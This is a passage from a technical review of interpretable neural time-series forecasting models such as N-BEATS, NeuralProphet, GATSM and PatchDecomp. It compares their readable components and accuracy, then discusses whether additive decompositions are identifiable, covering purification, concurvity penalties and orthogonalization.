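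Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability*, judge a forecast's inputs separately from its function, which helps to compare these models. They write a forecast as $\hat{y} = f(l)$, where $l$ contains the quantities that enter the final calculation and $f$ is the calculation itself, and they call the forecast interpretable only if both parts are. The inputs are interpretable if people understand what each one means, as with average sales over the past 28 days. The function is fully interpretable if people can understand it directly, as with a sum or a small decision tree. They class random forests as only partly interpretable, because people can follow each tree but not the combined result, and neural networks as black boxes.

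The inputs in this definition can be computed values as well as raw data. Sun and colleagues judge the result rather than the procedure, so a neural network may produce the trend and the seasonality as long as the last step is simple. The last step in all the models below is essentially a sum, but they differ in how they compute the numbers they add.

### Patterns in time

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a neural network that forecasts a series from its own past values alone. It consists of blocks. Each block takes in a window of past values, typically two to seven times as long as the forecast, and passes it through four layers of calculations to get two short lists of coefficients. The block multiplies the coefficients by fixed curves and adds up the results. One list gives the block's share of the forecast. The other gives a "backcast", the part of the past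 that the block can account for. The network subtracts the backcast from the window before the next block starts, and it adds all the partial forecasts together:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_\ell \hat{y}_\ell$$

In the readable version, the first three blocks produce the trend and the next three the seasonality. The trend is a polynomial of low degree, usually

$$\theta_0 + \theta_1 t + \theta_2 t^2$$

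where $t$ runs from 0 at the first forecast step to just under 1 at the last. Such a curve can turn only once, so it cannot imitate repeated ups and downs. The seasonality is a sum of waves:

$$\sum_i a_i \cos(2\pi i t) + b_i \sin(2\pi i t)$$

This invented example uses one trend block, one seasonality block and a shorter window than usual. A shop sold 98, 94, 90 and 98 thousand items in the past four quarters. The trend block's backcast is 92, 94, 96 and 98, which leaves +6, 0, −6 and 0 for the seasonality block. The two blocks then forecast the next four quarters.

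| Quarter | $t$ | Trend, $100 + 8t$ | Seasonality, $6\cos(2\pi t)$ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 100 | +6 | 106 |
| Second | 0.25 | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| Third | 0.5 | 104 | −6 | 98 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 106 | 0 | 106 |

The shop's manager can see that the model forecasts growth of 2,000 items a quarter, and can reject the forecast if a competitor is about to open next door. But the manager can't see why the network produced a growth coefficient of 8 instead of 5. In the published settings, each layer of the seasonality network has 2,048 units, so the connections between its four layers alone have more than 12 million weights. The network also calculates new coefficients whenever the window moves forward, so the manager can't learn a rule from this forecast and apply it to the next.

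The fixed curves make the parts of a forecast easier to read. Oreshkin and colleagues also trained an unrestricted version that learns its own curves. For the first quarter of one real series, scaled so that the highest actual value is 1, the fixed-curve version forecast 0.880 − 0.044 = 0.836 and the unrestricted version forecast 0.852 − 0.023 = 0.829. The actual value was 0.830. Two quarters later, the first part was almost unchanged at 0.883 in the fixed-curve version but had risen with the season to 0.907 in the unrestricted version. The two versions' totals were similar, but the unrestricted version's parts mixed trend and seasonality.

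Even in the readable version, "trend" and "seasonality" refer only to the shapes of the curves. For one series of yearly values, the seasonality part adds between 0.02 and 0.06 to every forecast, although yearly data have no seasons. Monthly forecasts cover 18 months, so the available waves repeat every 18 months, 9 months, 6 months and so on, and the network can only approximate a yearly cycle by mixing them. The seasonal formula also contains a constant (the cosine with $i = 0$), so the seasonality need not average zero. In the published monthly example, it averages −0.15 over the first year. A planner who used the trend, about 0.90, as the typical level would be overestimating the average forecast, which is 0.75.

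The readable version lost little accuracy on the main benchmarks of the time. The table gives percentage errors, with the best earlier result for comparison.

| Data | Readable | Unrestricted | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 competition, 100,000 series | 11.174 | 11.168 | 11.374 |
| M3 competition, 3,003 series | 12.43 | 12.47 | 12.71 |
| Tourism competition | 18.97 | 18.47 | 19.35 |

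On a set of electricity series, however, the readable version's error was 8 to 14% higher, depending on the test period.

These results come from the median forecast of 180 networks, which is harder to divide into parts than a single network's forecast. Suppose three networks forecast a trend plus seasonality of 100 + 5, 103 + 0 and 90 + 12. The median forecast is 103, but the median trend of 100 and the median seasonality of 5 add up to 105. An analyst who wants parts that add up to the forecast has to use a single network or take the mean of the networks instead of the median.

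NeuralProphet divides a forecast in a similar way but hides less. Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues (2021), in *NeuralProphet*, designed it as a successor to Prophet, a popular forecasting tool from Facebook. Its forecast has up to six parts:

$$\hat{y}_t = T(t) + S(t) + E(t) + F(t) + A(t) + L(t)$$

NeuralProphet divides a forecast into six parts: the trend, the seasonality, and the effects of holidays and other events, of influences whose future values are known, of the series' own recent values, and of other series' recent values. The trend is a chain of straight lines whose slope changes at certain dates, and the seasonality is again a sum of sines and cosines. Unlike N-BEATS, NeuralProphet fits the coefficients for trend and seasonality once and keeps them, so a reader who knows them can work out these two parts for any date.

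The user decides how readable the part for recent values is. By default, it is linear, and each past value has its own coefficient for each future step. Forecasting 24 hours from the past 100 hours therefore takes 2,400 coefficients, but a penalty can push most of them to zero and leave, for example, only those for the values from 1, 2, 3, 24, 48 and 72 hours ago. The user can also add hidden layers, which may improve accuracy. Triebe and colleagues concede that people can then no longer measure what a particular past value contributes to a particular forecast. People can only estimate the value's general importance from the size of the first layer's weights, and this size doesn't show whether the value raises or lowers the forecast.

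Triebe and colleagues reported that NeuralProphet was 55 to 92% more accurate than Prophet for short- and medium-term forecasts. Prophet does not use the latest values of a series as inputs, so it was a weak baseline for near-term forecasts.

N-BEATS also cannot use data that forecasters often have on outside influences such as the weather. Olivares, Challu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables*, added a third group of blocks for this data and called the model NBEATSx. It multiplies each outside influence by a coefficient, as a linear regression does, but the network sets new coefficients for each forecast. The researchers tested NBEATSx on hourly electricity prices in five markets, with six years of data per market and the last two years held back. The outside influences were official forecasts for the next day, such as total demand and wind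 power. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Market | N-BEATS | NBEATSx, readable | NBEATSx, unrestricted | Ordinary deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 2.08 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Part of the United States | 3.49 | 2.90 | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| Belgium | 6.84 | 6.11 | 5.95 | 5.87 |
| France | 4.74 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.87 |
| Germany | 5.31 | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.41 |

The outside influences mattered far more than the choice between readable and unrestricted curves. Olivares and colleagues illustrate this with 18 December 2017, when high demand raised Nordic prices. N-BEATS missed much of the rise, and NBEATSx attributed it to demand. They chose an unusually favourable day for this comparison and say the two models differ less on most other days. They also averaged four networks with the ordinary mean, so the averaged parts still add up to the averaged forecast.

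### Effects of known influences

The coefficients of an ordinary linear regression stay the same for every case, whereas those of NBEATSx change from day to day. Ozyegen, Wang and Cevik (2023), in *DANLIP*, describe the general form of such models as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_f \gamma_f(x)\, x_f$$

where each coefficient $\gamma_f$ can depend on the whole input $x$. In their own model, sums of this kind give both the mean of a forecast and, after a final conversion, its spread. They point out that the products $\gamma_f(x)\, x_f$ are contributions, which can be positive or negative. Many other networks provide only importance scores, which tell a shop that the price mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

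This form is much less restrictive than it looks. If a black box forecasts sales of 120 items at a price of €4, anyone can write the forecast as 30 × 4 and call 30 the coefficient of price. This works for any forecast as long as the price isn't zero. A reader can learn something about the model from its coefficients only if the designer limits what those coefficients can depend on.

Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, introduce such a limit. Their model for shops starts with a level, which it calculates from past sales, product information and the date. It then adds the effects of influences that the shop knows in advance, in an order that the user chooses:

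$$\hat{y} = \text{level} + c_1(z_1)\, z_1 + c_2(z_1, z_2)\, z_2 + c_3(z_1, z_2, z_3)\, z_3 + \dots$$

Each coefficient $c_i$ can depend on the past, the product, its own influence and earlier influences, but not on later ones. In the experiments, the order was weekday, price, promotion, holiday.

Suppose the level for a product is 200 items. Saturday adds 40, a price 10% below the recent average adds 30, and a promotion adds 50, for a forecast of 320. If the manager cancels the promotion but keeps the lower price, the forecast falls to 270, and the other three numbers stay the same because they cannot depend on the promotion. The effect of moving the promotion to a Tuesday is harder to predict, because the coefficients for price and promotion can depend on the weekday. With NBEATSx, changing any one influence could change every coefficient.

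The order also determines which term includes a joint effect. If promotions work especially well on Saturdays, the extra sales appear under "promotion", since the weekday effect cannot depend on promotions. If the order were reversed, they would appear under "weekday".

Neural networks with attention calculate the level and the coefficients. Feddersen and Cleophas acknowledge that this part is opaque. They compare the networks to human experts, who can also give simple reasons without knowing how their brains produced them. The comparison is fair, but it suggests that the opaque part is closer to Lipton's post-hoc interpretation than to transparency.

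They tested the model on daily sales from three retailers, forecasting up to two weeks ahead. They compared it mainly with the temporal fusion transformer, a neural network that gives importance scores but no contributions. The table also includes exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales more weight than older ones and was the best of the three statistical methods they tried. The table reports average percentage errors.

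| Retailer | Products in particular stores | Hierarchical additive model | Temporal fusion transformer | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 221 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Favorita | 287 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 26.1 |
| An unnamed retailer | 193 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 54.1 |

The additive model performed about as well as the transformer and trained in about half the time or less. However, Feddersen and Cleophas did not tune either network thoroughly, and they selected products with high and steady sales, so the results may not hold for products that sell only occasionally.

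One of their examples shows a limitation of the additive structure. A product at Favorita was on promotion for several days, except for one day in the middle, when sales stayed high. The transformer predicted the high sales on that day. The additive model could not account for the promotions on the surrounding days, because it multiplies the promotion coefficient by zero on a day without a promotion. It has no built-in way to represent delayed effects, although a user could add features such as "promotion yesterday".

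The terms need not show causes, as in Lipton's vaccination example. If a shop raised prices whenever it expected high demand, the model might associate higher prices with higher sales. Feddersen and Cleophas warn about this and note that no study had yet compared analysts working with a forecast divided into parts to those working with a black box. They cite a case study in which managers adjusted forecasts more successfully when the software listed the influences used in the forecast.

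Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, deal with delayed effects by giving every past reading its own term. Their model, GATSM, first converts each reading with a shape function, as a neural additive model does. It uses the same function for a feature at every moment, which keeps the number of curves small. Attention weights then determine how much each moment counts. The contribution of feature $m$ at time $u$ to a prediction at time $t$ is

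$$\sum_k a_{k,t,u}\, w_{k,m}\, s_m(x_{u,m})$$

where $s_m$ is the shape function. The index $k$ stands for the attention "heads", which are separate sets of attention weights $a$, and $w_{k,m}$ is the fixed weight of feature $m$ in head $k$.

The contributions are faithful because the model actually adds them up. But the attention weights come from a calculation that nobody can read, which depends on all the features and the whole history up to that point. If a sulphur dioxide reading has a converted value of 0.5 and a total weight of 0.2, it adds 0.1. With a different history, the same reading at the same hour might have a weight of 0.05 and add only 0.025. Xiong and colleagues' gated experts have the same problem.

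The plots of whole features can hide even more. Kim and colleagues draw one curve per feature by adding up the heads without their attention weights. If a feature has a weight of +1 in one head and −1 in another, its curve is flat at zero. But if a certain moment has an attention weight of 0.8 in the first head and 0.2 in the second, a converted reading of 1 contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a feature, so a reader also has to check the contributions to individual predictions.

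Kim and colleagues compared GATSM with 15 other models on eight datasets and found that it had the best average rank. Only three of the datasets involve predicting a number. The table shows how much of the variation the models explained on these three, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Data | GATSM | Transformer | Earlier additive model for time series | Linear model, latest readings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
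| Energy | 0.493 | 0.263 | 0.304 | 0.482 |
| Rainfall | 0.073 | 0.098 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Air quality | 0.583 | 0.711 | 0.548 | 0.241 |

GATSM was the best additive model on all three datasets. The authors call its performance comparable to the transformer's, but on the air quality data GATSM left 42% of the variation unexplained, compared with 29% for the transformer. On the energy data, a plain linear model did about as well, and results varied so much between runs that the differences between models mean little.

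Because the model is readable, people can see relationships in its air quality curves that need explaining. In these curves, particle pollution falls once sulphur dioxide and ozone exceed certain levels, although high levels of both usually accompany bad air. Kim and colleagues suspect that the data had too few readings in that range or that other features interfere. In the model, wind reduces pollution at low speeds but increases it at high speeds, and they attribute the increase to dust.

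Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino (2025), in *From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models*, use additive parts to forecast a whole range of possible electricity prices. An electricity trader wants to know how bad things could get as well as the most likely price. Their model therefore predicts 99 percentiles for each hour of the next day. The 5th percentile is the price that the market should undercut only 5% of the time. Each percentile has its own sum:

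$$\hat{q}_{h,\gamma} = \beta_{h,\gamma} + \sum_i V_{h,\gamma,i}\, f_i(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is the hour, $\gamma$ is the percentile and $f_i$ is the shape function for feature $i$. The shape functions are mixtures of shared curves, as in Radenovic and colleagues' neural basis models.

Suppose all the other terms for 6 p.m. put the 5th percentile at €60 and the 95th at €110. Strong wind subtracts €20 from the 5th percentile and €8 from the 95th, which moves them to €40 and €102. A trader can see that wind lowers the price and widens the gap between the percentiles from €50 to €62. A model that forecast only one price would show only the drop in price.

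Training penalises errors unequally. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each euro the true price is above the forecast and 0.05 for each euro it is below. The total penalty is lowest when the price exceeds the forecast about 5% of the time.

The model is easier to read because each feature has only one curve $f_i$, which the numbers $V$ can stretch, shrink or turn upside down for a particular hour and percentile. A reader who knows the curve for wind needs only one more number to know its effect on any of the 24 × 99 = 2,376 outputs. This restriction also prevents the model from giving wind a gradual effect on low prices and a sudden one on high prices. The whole model is still long because it has many features, including 72 from past prices alone.

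The test covered German and Belgian prices from October 2023 to September 2024. The table gives the mean absolute error and the share of prices that fell within the range that should contain 90% of them. The distribution models assume a formula for the distribution and predict its parameters.

| Model | Germany: error | Germany: in range | Belgium: error | Belgium: in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
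| Additive, percentiles | 10.41 | 91.1% | 12.83 | 88.9% |
| Unrestricted network, percentiles | 10.63 | 83.1% | 13.43 | 84.4% |
| Additive, distribution | 10.23 | 91.3% | 12.76 | 87.9% |
| Unrestricted network, distribution | 10.50 | 91.4% | 13.43 | 89.0% |

Both additive models had lower errors than the unrestricted versions. The unrestricted percentile network was also overconfident, perhaps because it overfitted the training data. The additive percentile model had slightly higher errors than the additive distribution model, but it avoided that model's occasional forecasts of extremely negative prices. Brusaferri and colleagues trained it five times and got similar curves each time, although they caution that many of the features overlap.

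### Stretches of the past

A forecaster may also want to know which part of the past a forecast relies on. *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) divides each input series into stretches of equal length, called patches, and gives each patch its own contribution. For electricity prices, a patch is one day. The model uses the past week of prices and of five other series, such as demand and the day of the week, plus the next day's values for those five. That makes 6 × 7 + 5 = 47 contributions, few enough to show in one chart.

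PatchDecomp converts each patch separately into a list of numbers. It then uses attention to take weighted averages of these lists, and a linear step turns the result into a forecast. Because the model mixes the patches only once and every later step is linear, the forecast is exactly a sum of contributions from the individual patches. Most transformers mix their inputs many times, so nobody can break their forecasts into such a sum.

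However, the size of one patch's contribution can depend on the others. A simplified, invented example has three patches with values of 50, 40 and 100 and attention weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15:

$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.25 \times 40 + 0.15 \times 100 = 30 + 10 + 15 = 55$$

The first patch is yesterday's prices, and the third is tomorrow's demand. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a new demand forecast raises the third weight to 0.4, the other two shrink in proportion. Yesterday's contribution then falls from 30 to about 21, even though yesterday's prices are the same. The model also rescales each series by its average and spread over the past week, so changing one day of prices slightly changes the rescaled values for the other six.

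Tomioka and Yoshimura tested whether patches with large contributions really matter to the forecast. They replaced the top 5 to 15% of patches with average values, ran the model again and measured how much the forecast changed:

$$\frac{1}{TH} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{MAE}\bigl(F(x_t),\, F(x_{t \setminus k})\bigr)$$

Here $x_{t \setminus k}$ is the input without its top $k$ percent of patches, $T$ is the length of the test data and $H$ is the length of the forecast. They then removed the same number of patches at random. Removing the top patches changed the forecast more than removing random ones in all five electricity markets. This is good evidence that the contributions identify the patches that most affect the forecast. Nguyen and colleagues' test of engine heatmaps had no such random comparison.

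Removing the inputs that a temporal fusion transformer ranked highest also had a smaller effect. This comparison is weaker, because the transformer's forecasts may change less when any input is missing. The test also checks only the ranking of the patches, not the size of their contributions. In the example above, removing yesterday's prices would not necessarily change the forecast by 30, because the attention weights would change too.

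Tomioka and Yoshimura trained PatchDecomp five times per market and found that it emphasised roughly the same patches each time, while the transformer's emphasis varied more in some markets. PatchDecomp cannot show the contribution of fixed information, such as a product's category, because it mixes this information into every patch at the start. Any influence of the fixed information is therefore hidden in the patches' contributions.

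PatchDecomp had the lowest mean absolute error of six models in the American and Belgian markets, at 3.23 and 5.36. In Germany its error was 4.96, compared with 4.58 for the temporal fusion transformer. In the Nordic market its error was 2.26, almost the same as the 2.27 for NBEATSx in the same comparison. In their 2021 study of that market, Olivares and colleagues measured an error of only 1.62 for the readable NBEATSx, but they retrained their networks every day, averaged four of them and used a longer test period.

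PatchDecomp's results were uneven on seven other benchmarks, tested without external variables. It did very well on hourly temperatures of electrical transformers. But on one set of transformer temperatures recorded every 15 minutes, its squared error for 192-step forecasts was 0.569, compared with 0.333 for DLinear, a simple linear model whose weights people can inspect directly.

### Interpretable inputs are not enough

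N-BEATS, NBEATSx and NeuralProphet are all interpretable by Sun and colleagues' definition, because they add up parts that have a meaning. The definition doesn't distinguish between them, although they differ greatly in transparency.

| Model | What people can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | The trend and seasonal curves of each forecast | How past values determine the curves |
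| NBEATSx | The same, plus the effect of each outside influence in that forecast | How the network sets the coefficients |
| NeuralProphet, linear version | Every coefficient | Nothing, but there may be thousands of coefficients |
| Hierarchical additive model | The level, the effects and what each effect can depend on | How the networks set the level and the coefficients |
| GATSM | The contribution of each reading | How the history determines the attention weights |
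| Quantile neural basis model | One curve per feature and its scale for each output | Only the inner workings of the network that draws the curves |
| PatchDecomp | The contribution of each stretch of the past | How the patches determine the attention weights |

The hidden step matters because even a black box can have a simple last step. It could produce a single number called "expected demand", which the final calculation leaves unchanged. If a test required only understandable parts and a simple last step, this forecast would pass even though nobody could follow how it was made. A useful test must therefore also cover what limits each part. Each part of the quantile model can depend on only one feature, so a plot describes it completely, whereas the trend in N-BEATS can depend on the whole window of past values and is limited only in its shape.

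Sun and colleagues propose a model of their own that relies on the more generous definition. They argue that a plain sum is too rigid because its parts influence each other, as with promotions and advertising, so they let a neural network adjust the parts:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, \hat{l}_i + \varepsilon$$

The $\hat{l}_i$ are preliminary estimates of the parts, the weights $w_i$ add up to the number of parts, and $\varepsilon$ is a residual. If the preliminary estimates are 60 sales from the trend and 40 from a promotion, weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and a residual of 3 give 66 + 36 + 3 = 105 sales. Sun and colleagues report accuracy gains of 8.76% for sales at the Chinese retailer JD.com and 77.99% for a public dataset of electricity loads.

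They consider the weighted sum to be as interpretable as a plain sum, because people can treat 66 and 36 as new estimates of the two parts. People can interpret the last step this way, but they cannot see why the network moved four sales away from the promotion. The residual is also unrestricted, like the recurrent network in the engine model, and the formula does not limit its size.

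## Are the displayed parts the only ones that fit?

When a model forecasts by adding up parts, the reader sees one set of parts, but a different set may add up to exactly the same forecasts. The parts are identifiable if the data and the model's constraints allow only one set. If they allow several, training produces one of them, and the display does not show the others.

### Moving effects between curves and pair terms

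Suppose a demand model adds 1,000 MW on days that are both cold and at a weekend, and nothing on other days. Let $x_1$ be 1 on cold days and 0 on mild ones, and let $x_2$ be 1 at weekends and 0 on working days. In thousands of megawatts, the model is then $x_1x_2$, a pair term without any single-feature effects. But it is also true that

$$x_1x_2 = 0.25 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) + (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$$

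for all four kinds of day. Someone who reads the left side will say that cold has no effect of its own. Someone who reads the right side will say that cold adds 500 MW on average. Both have read the model correctly.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that even the kind of interaction can be ambiguous. A model that responds when both conditions hold seems very different from one that responds when at least one holds. Yet the second model equals

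$$0.75 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) - (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$$

so the two can have the same single-feature effects and pair terms that differ only in sign.

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) is a convention that removes this freedom. A pair term may contain only what single-feature effects cannot express. If $f_{12}(i,j)$ is the pair term's value for a combination of features and $w_{ij}$ is how common that combination is, the convention requires

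$$\sum_i w_{ij}\, f_{12}(i,j) = 0 \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij}\, f_{12}(i,j) = 0 \text{ for every } i$$

Each curve, and every row and column of the heat map, must therefore average to zero. Except in degenerate datasets, only one split meets these conditions.

Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm "purifies" a finished model by moving averages out of the pair terms. The heat map for $x_1x_2$ contains a single 1, for cold weekends, and three zeros. The cold row averages 0.5, so the algorithm subtracts 0.5 from both of its entries and adds 0.5 to the effect of cold. The weekend column now averages 0.25 and the working-day column −0.25, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the effect of the type of day. Finally, it moves the average of the cold effect, 0.25, to the constant, which gives the long formula above. The forecasts never change, because the algorithm adds to one term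 whatever it subtracts from another. When some combinations are more common than others, removing the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats the process until the remaining averages are almost zero.

In a model of California house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification, but not after. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the curve for age. It considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because that feature appeared in many pair terms, even though the training program had fitted the curves before the pairs.

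The convention also depends on the weights $w_{ij}$. In the earlier example of four invented days, cold raised demand by 6,000 MW on a working day and by 10,000 MW at the weekend. The effect of cold is 8,000 MW if both kinds of day count equally, and about 7,100 MW if five days in seven are working days. An analyst who treats working days as the baseline will report 6,000 MW and put the other 4,000 MW in the pair term. When Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate the COMPAS risk score, the strength of the single-feature effects varied significantly with the weights they chose. They conclude that an audit of such a score has to state the weights used.

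Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, purify by regression instead. They fit two curves to each pair term, one per feature, and move whatever the curves explain into the single-feature terms. They warn that without this step a pair term can absorb part of a single-feature effect, creating a false interaction or distorting the size of a real one.

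Purification has limits when features are strongly correlated. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, give the example of $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. If the two features are nearly equal, $x_1x_2$ is nearly $x_1^2$, a curve in one feature. If a program fits the single-feature curves first, they will absorb part of the interaction, and the pair term will look weaker than it is.

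### Temperature and month

Correlated features cause problems even without pair terms. Suppose a demand model has one curve for temperature and one for the month. A normal day is 4 °C in January and 12 °C in April (all figures here are invented). The table shows two models, with values in megawatts above or below the average.

| Day | Model A: temperature | Model A: month | Model B: temperature | Model B: month |
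|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, 4 °C | +8,000 | 0 | +2,000 | +6,000 |
| April, 12 °C | −8,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −6,000 |
| January, −2 °C | +20,000 | 0 | +5,000 | +6,000 |

Model A adds 2,000 MW for each degree below 8 °C, and model B adds only 500. Their forecasts are identical on normal days but differ by 9,000 MW in a cold wave. Only unusually warm or cold days can show which model is better, so if the records contain few of them, a little noise can determine which one appears better.

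This is concurvity. It is perfect if there are functions $g_i$, not all zero, for which

$$c_0 + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_p(x_p) = 0$$

on every record. Anyone can add these functions to the model's curves without changing a single prediction on the data.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, reduce concurvity during training. They add a penalty to the usual error, equal to a chosen strength multiplied by

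$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\text{Corr}\bigl(f_i(X_i),\, f_j(X_j)\bigr)\bigr|$$

which is the average correlation between the outputs of two curves, ignoring its sign. If all these correlations are exactly zero, concurvity is impossible.

One of their examples uses NeuralProphet with a daily and a weekly pattern. The weekly pattern is a sum of waves that repeat once a week, twice a week and so on. The seventh repeats seven times a week, or once a day, so it also belongs to the daily pattern. The weekly part can then contain a large daily wave that the daily part cancels. NeuralProphet's default settings avoid this by allowing only three weekly waves, but the fit is poor on data with sudden steps. With 400 waves in each part, the fit was almost exact but the parts cancelled each other. Adding the penalty separated them again, with only a small increase in error.

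Siems and colleagues also trained neural additive models on the California house prices, from 60 random starting points with the penalty and 60 without it. The penalty reduced $R$ from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical test error by 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64. It also shrank the curves for population and number of households, which were large without it but mostly cancelled each other out. The curve for median income, which is largely unrelated to the other features, hardly changed.

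The penalty favors uncorrelated parts, but the true effects may be correlated. When Siems and colleagues gave a model two identical features, the penalty made it use one and ignore the other, but not always the same one. Similarly, the importance of latitude and longitude was high in some runs and low in others. A reader with only one of these models might conclude that longitude hardly matters for house prices. If temperature and month both affect demand, their true effects are correlated, so the penalty pushes the model away from those effects, which may partly explain the higher error.

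### The engine model's neural network

Kraus and Feuerriegel's engine model can divide a forecast among its parts in even more ways, because its recurrent network receives the engine's age $t$ and the current sensor readings $X_t$, the same inputs as the two readable terms. Suppose the lifetime curve, the linear term and the network contribute 60 − 15 + 5 = 50 cycles. A model with a higher lifetime curve and a network that makes up for it could contribute 70 − 15 − 5 = 50 cycles. The network's contribution changes from positive to negative while the forecast stays the same, yet Kraus and Feuerriegel suggest that a negative contribution indicates strong deterioration over time.

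The linear term has the same problem. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, split a network's output into a linear part $m^T x$ and a remainder $r(x)$:

$$\beta^T x + \underbrace{m^T x + r(x)}_{\text{network}} = (\beta + m)^T x + r(x)$$

Both $\beta$ and $\beta + m$ are therefore possible coefficients for the readable term, and forecast accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

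The engine model has some constraints, since its lifetime curve must follow a particular distribution and its priors favour some parameter values over others. But the prior for the average logarithm of the lifetime has a standard deviation of 1, which easily allows typical lifetimes 2.7 times longer or shorter. Where the priors do determine the split, it is a result of those priors rather than a finding about engines.

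Kraus and Feuerriegel suggest why the network contributes little. Training moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and the current readings are very informative, so they think training probably improves the readable terms first and the network only afterwards. This is plausible, but they do not test it. Their program adjusts all three terms at the same time, and it uses Adam, a training method that rescales the steps for each parameter, so parameters with a weak influence on the error can still change quickly.

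Other experiments suggest that the result varies. In *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, Rügamer (2023) trained linear terms and neural networks together on simulated data with known coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5. Without further constraints, the typical error in the coefficients was usually above 1.5. With ten features, guessing zero for every coefficient would give an error of about 1.6. In a model of American flight delays, however, most readable curves needed only minor corrections, and the main exceptions were those for scheduled departure and arrival times. Training may therefore assign effects to the readable parts first in some models, but readers cannot assume that it does.

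Kraus and Feuerriegel also tried to enforce this order by fitting the lifetime curve and the linear term first, then training the network on the remaining errors. The mean absolute error rose to 16.209 cycles. They do not say which of their joint models they compare this with, so the increase is either 8% (from 15.061) or 22% (from 13.267). They suspect that separate stages prevent the terms from sharing information. The result also counts somewhat against their explanation of the joint model, because if joint training filled the readable terms first, the two procedures should give similar forecasts.

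The readable terms in the two-stage model have a clear meaning, because they give the best forecast they can make without the network. For a reader, this may be worth the model's extra error.

### Removing the overlap

A designer can instead penalise the size of the network's output, so that the network contributes only where the readable terms fail. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, show that this works if the readable part is an ordinary linear combination of fixed functions. It can fail if the designer also penalises the coefficients to keep the readable formula short. Suppose the true coefficient is 1. With a penalty of 1 on the network's squared output and 0.5 on the coefficient's size, training minimises

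$$(1 - w - g)^2 + g^2 + 0.5\,w$$

where $w$ is the readable coefficient and $g$ is the network's share. The solution is $w = 0.5$ and $g = 0.25$. The readable term could have expressed the whole effect, but the network takes over part of it. This matters for the engine study because half of its structured-effect networks have a penalty of this kind on the linear term. Richter and Kilbertus solve the problem by penalising the overlap between the network and the readable functions directly.

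Rügamer, Kolb and Klein remove the overlap completely, by a method called orthogonalization. They project the network's last layer so that nothing in its output is a linear function of the readable features. The model becomes

$$\eta = X\beta + (I - P_X)\,U\gamma$$

where $U\gamma$ is the network's output and $P_X$ is the matrix that extracts its linear part. All linear effects then have to appear in $\beta$. Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021), in *deepregression*, describe software that adds this step automatically whenever a network and a readable term share features.

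Orthogonalizing during training removes the network's entire output if a training batch has fewer records than the linear term has features, and these batches are usually small. In the engine model, applying all 15 summary formulas to all 21 sensors would give 315 features, which exceeds the number of records in many batches. Orthogonalizing also slows training and can make the forecast for one case depend on which other cases are in the same batch.

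Rügamer's later method therefore runs after training. It fits a linear regression to the network's output, adds the resulting coefficients to those of the readable term and subtracts the regression's fitted values from the network's output. The table shows an invented example with one sensor, whose coefficient changes from −10 to −13.

| Sensor reading | Linear term before | Network before | Linear term after | Network after | Sum |
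|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +10 | +5 | +13 | +2 | +15 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| +1 | −10 | −1 | −13 | +2 | −11 |

This method leaves the sums unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy. In a test on aerofoil noise, its squared error was 6, compared with 113 for orthogonalization during training, which was hardly better than the 119 for an additive model without a network.

Newer models still use these methods. *findr* (2026), a credit-risk model, projects the linear effects out of its network. *LiD-GLM* (2026) starts from a fitted linear model and limits how sharply the network can depart from it. This reduces the overlap between the two parts, but complete identifiability still requires orthogonalization after training.

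Orthogonalization determines which term gets the shared linear effects, but it does not make the network readable. In the table, the network still adds +2, −4 and +2 as the reading rises, so the coefficient of −13 is only part of the sensor's effect. The regression also attributes to the readable term anything that varies with its features. In the engine model, for example, part of the influence of last week's readings would count as an effect of today's, because the two are usually similar. Orthogonalizing the network against the linear term also does not separate the linear term from the lifetime curve, and both tend to fall as an engine wears out.

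### Many good models

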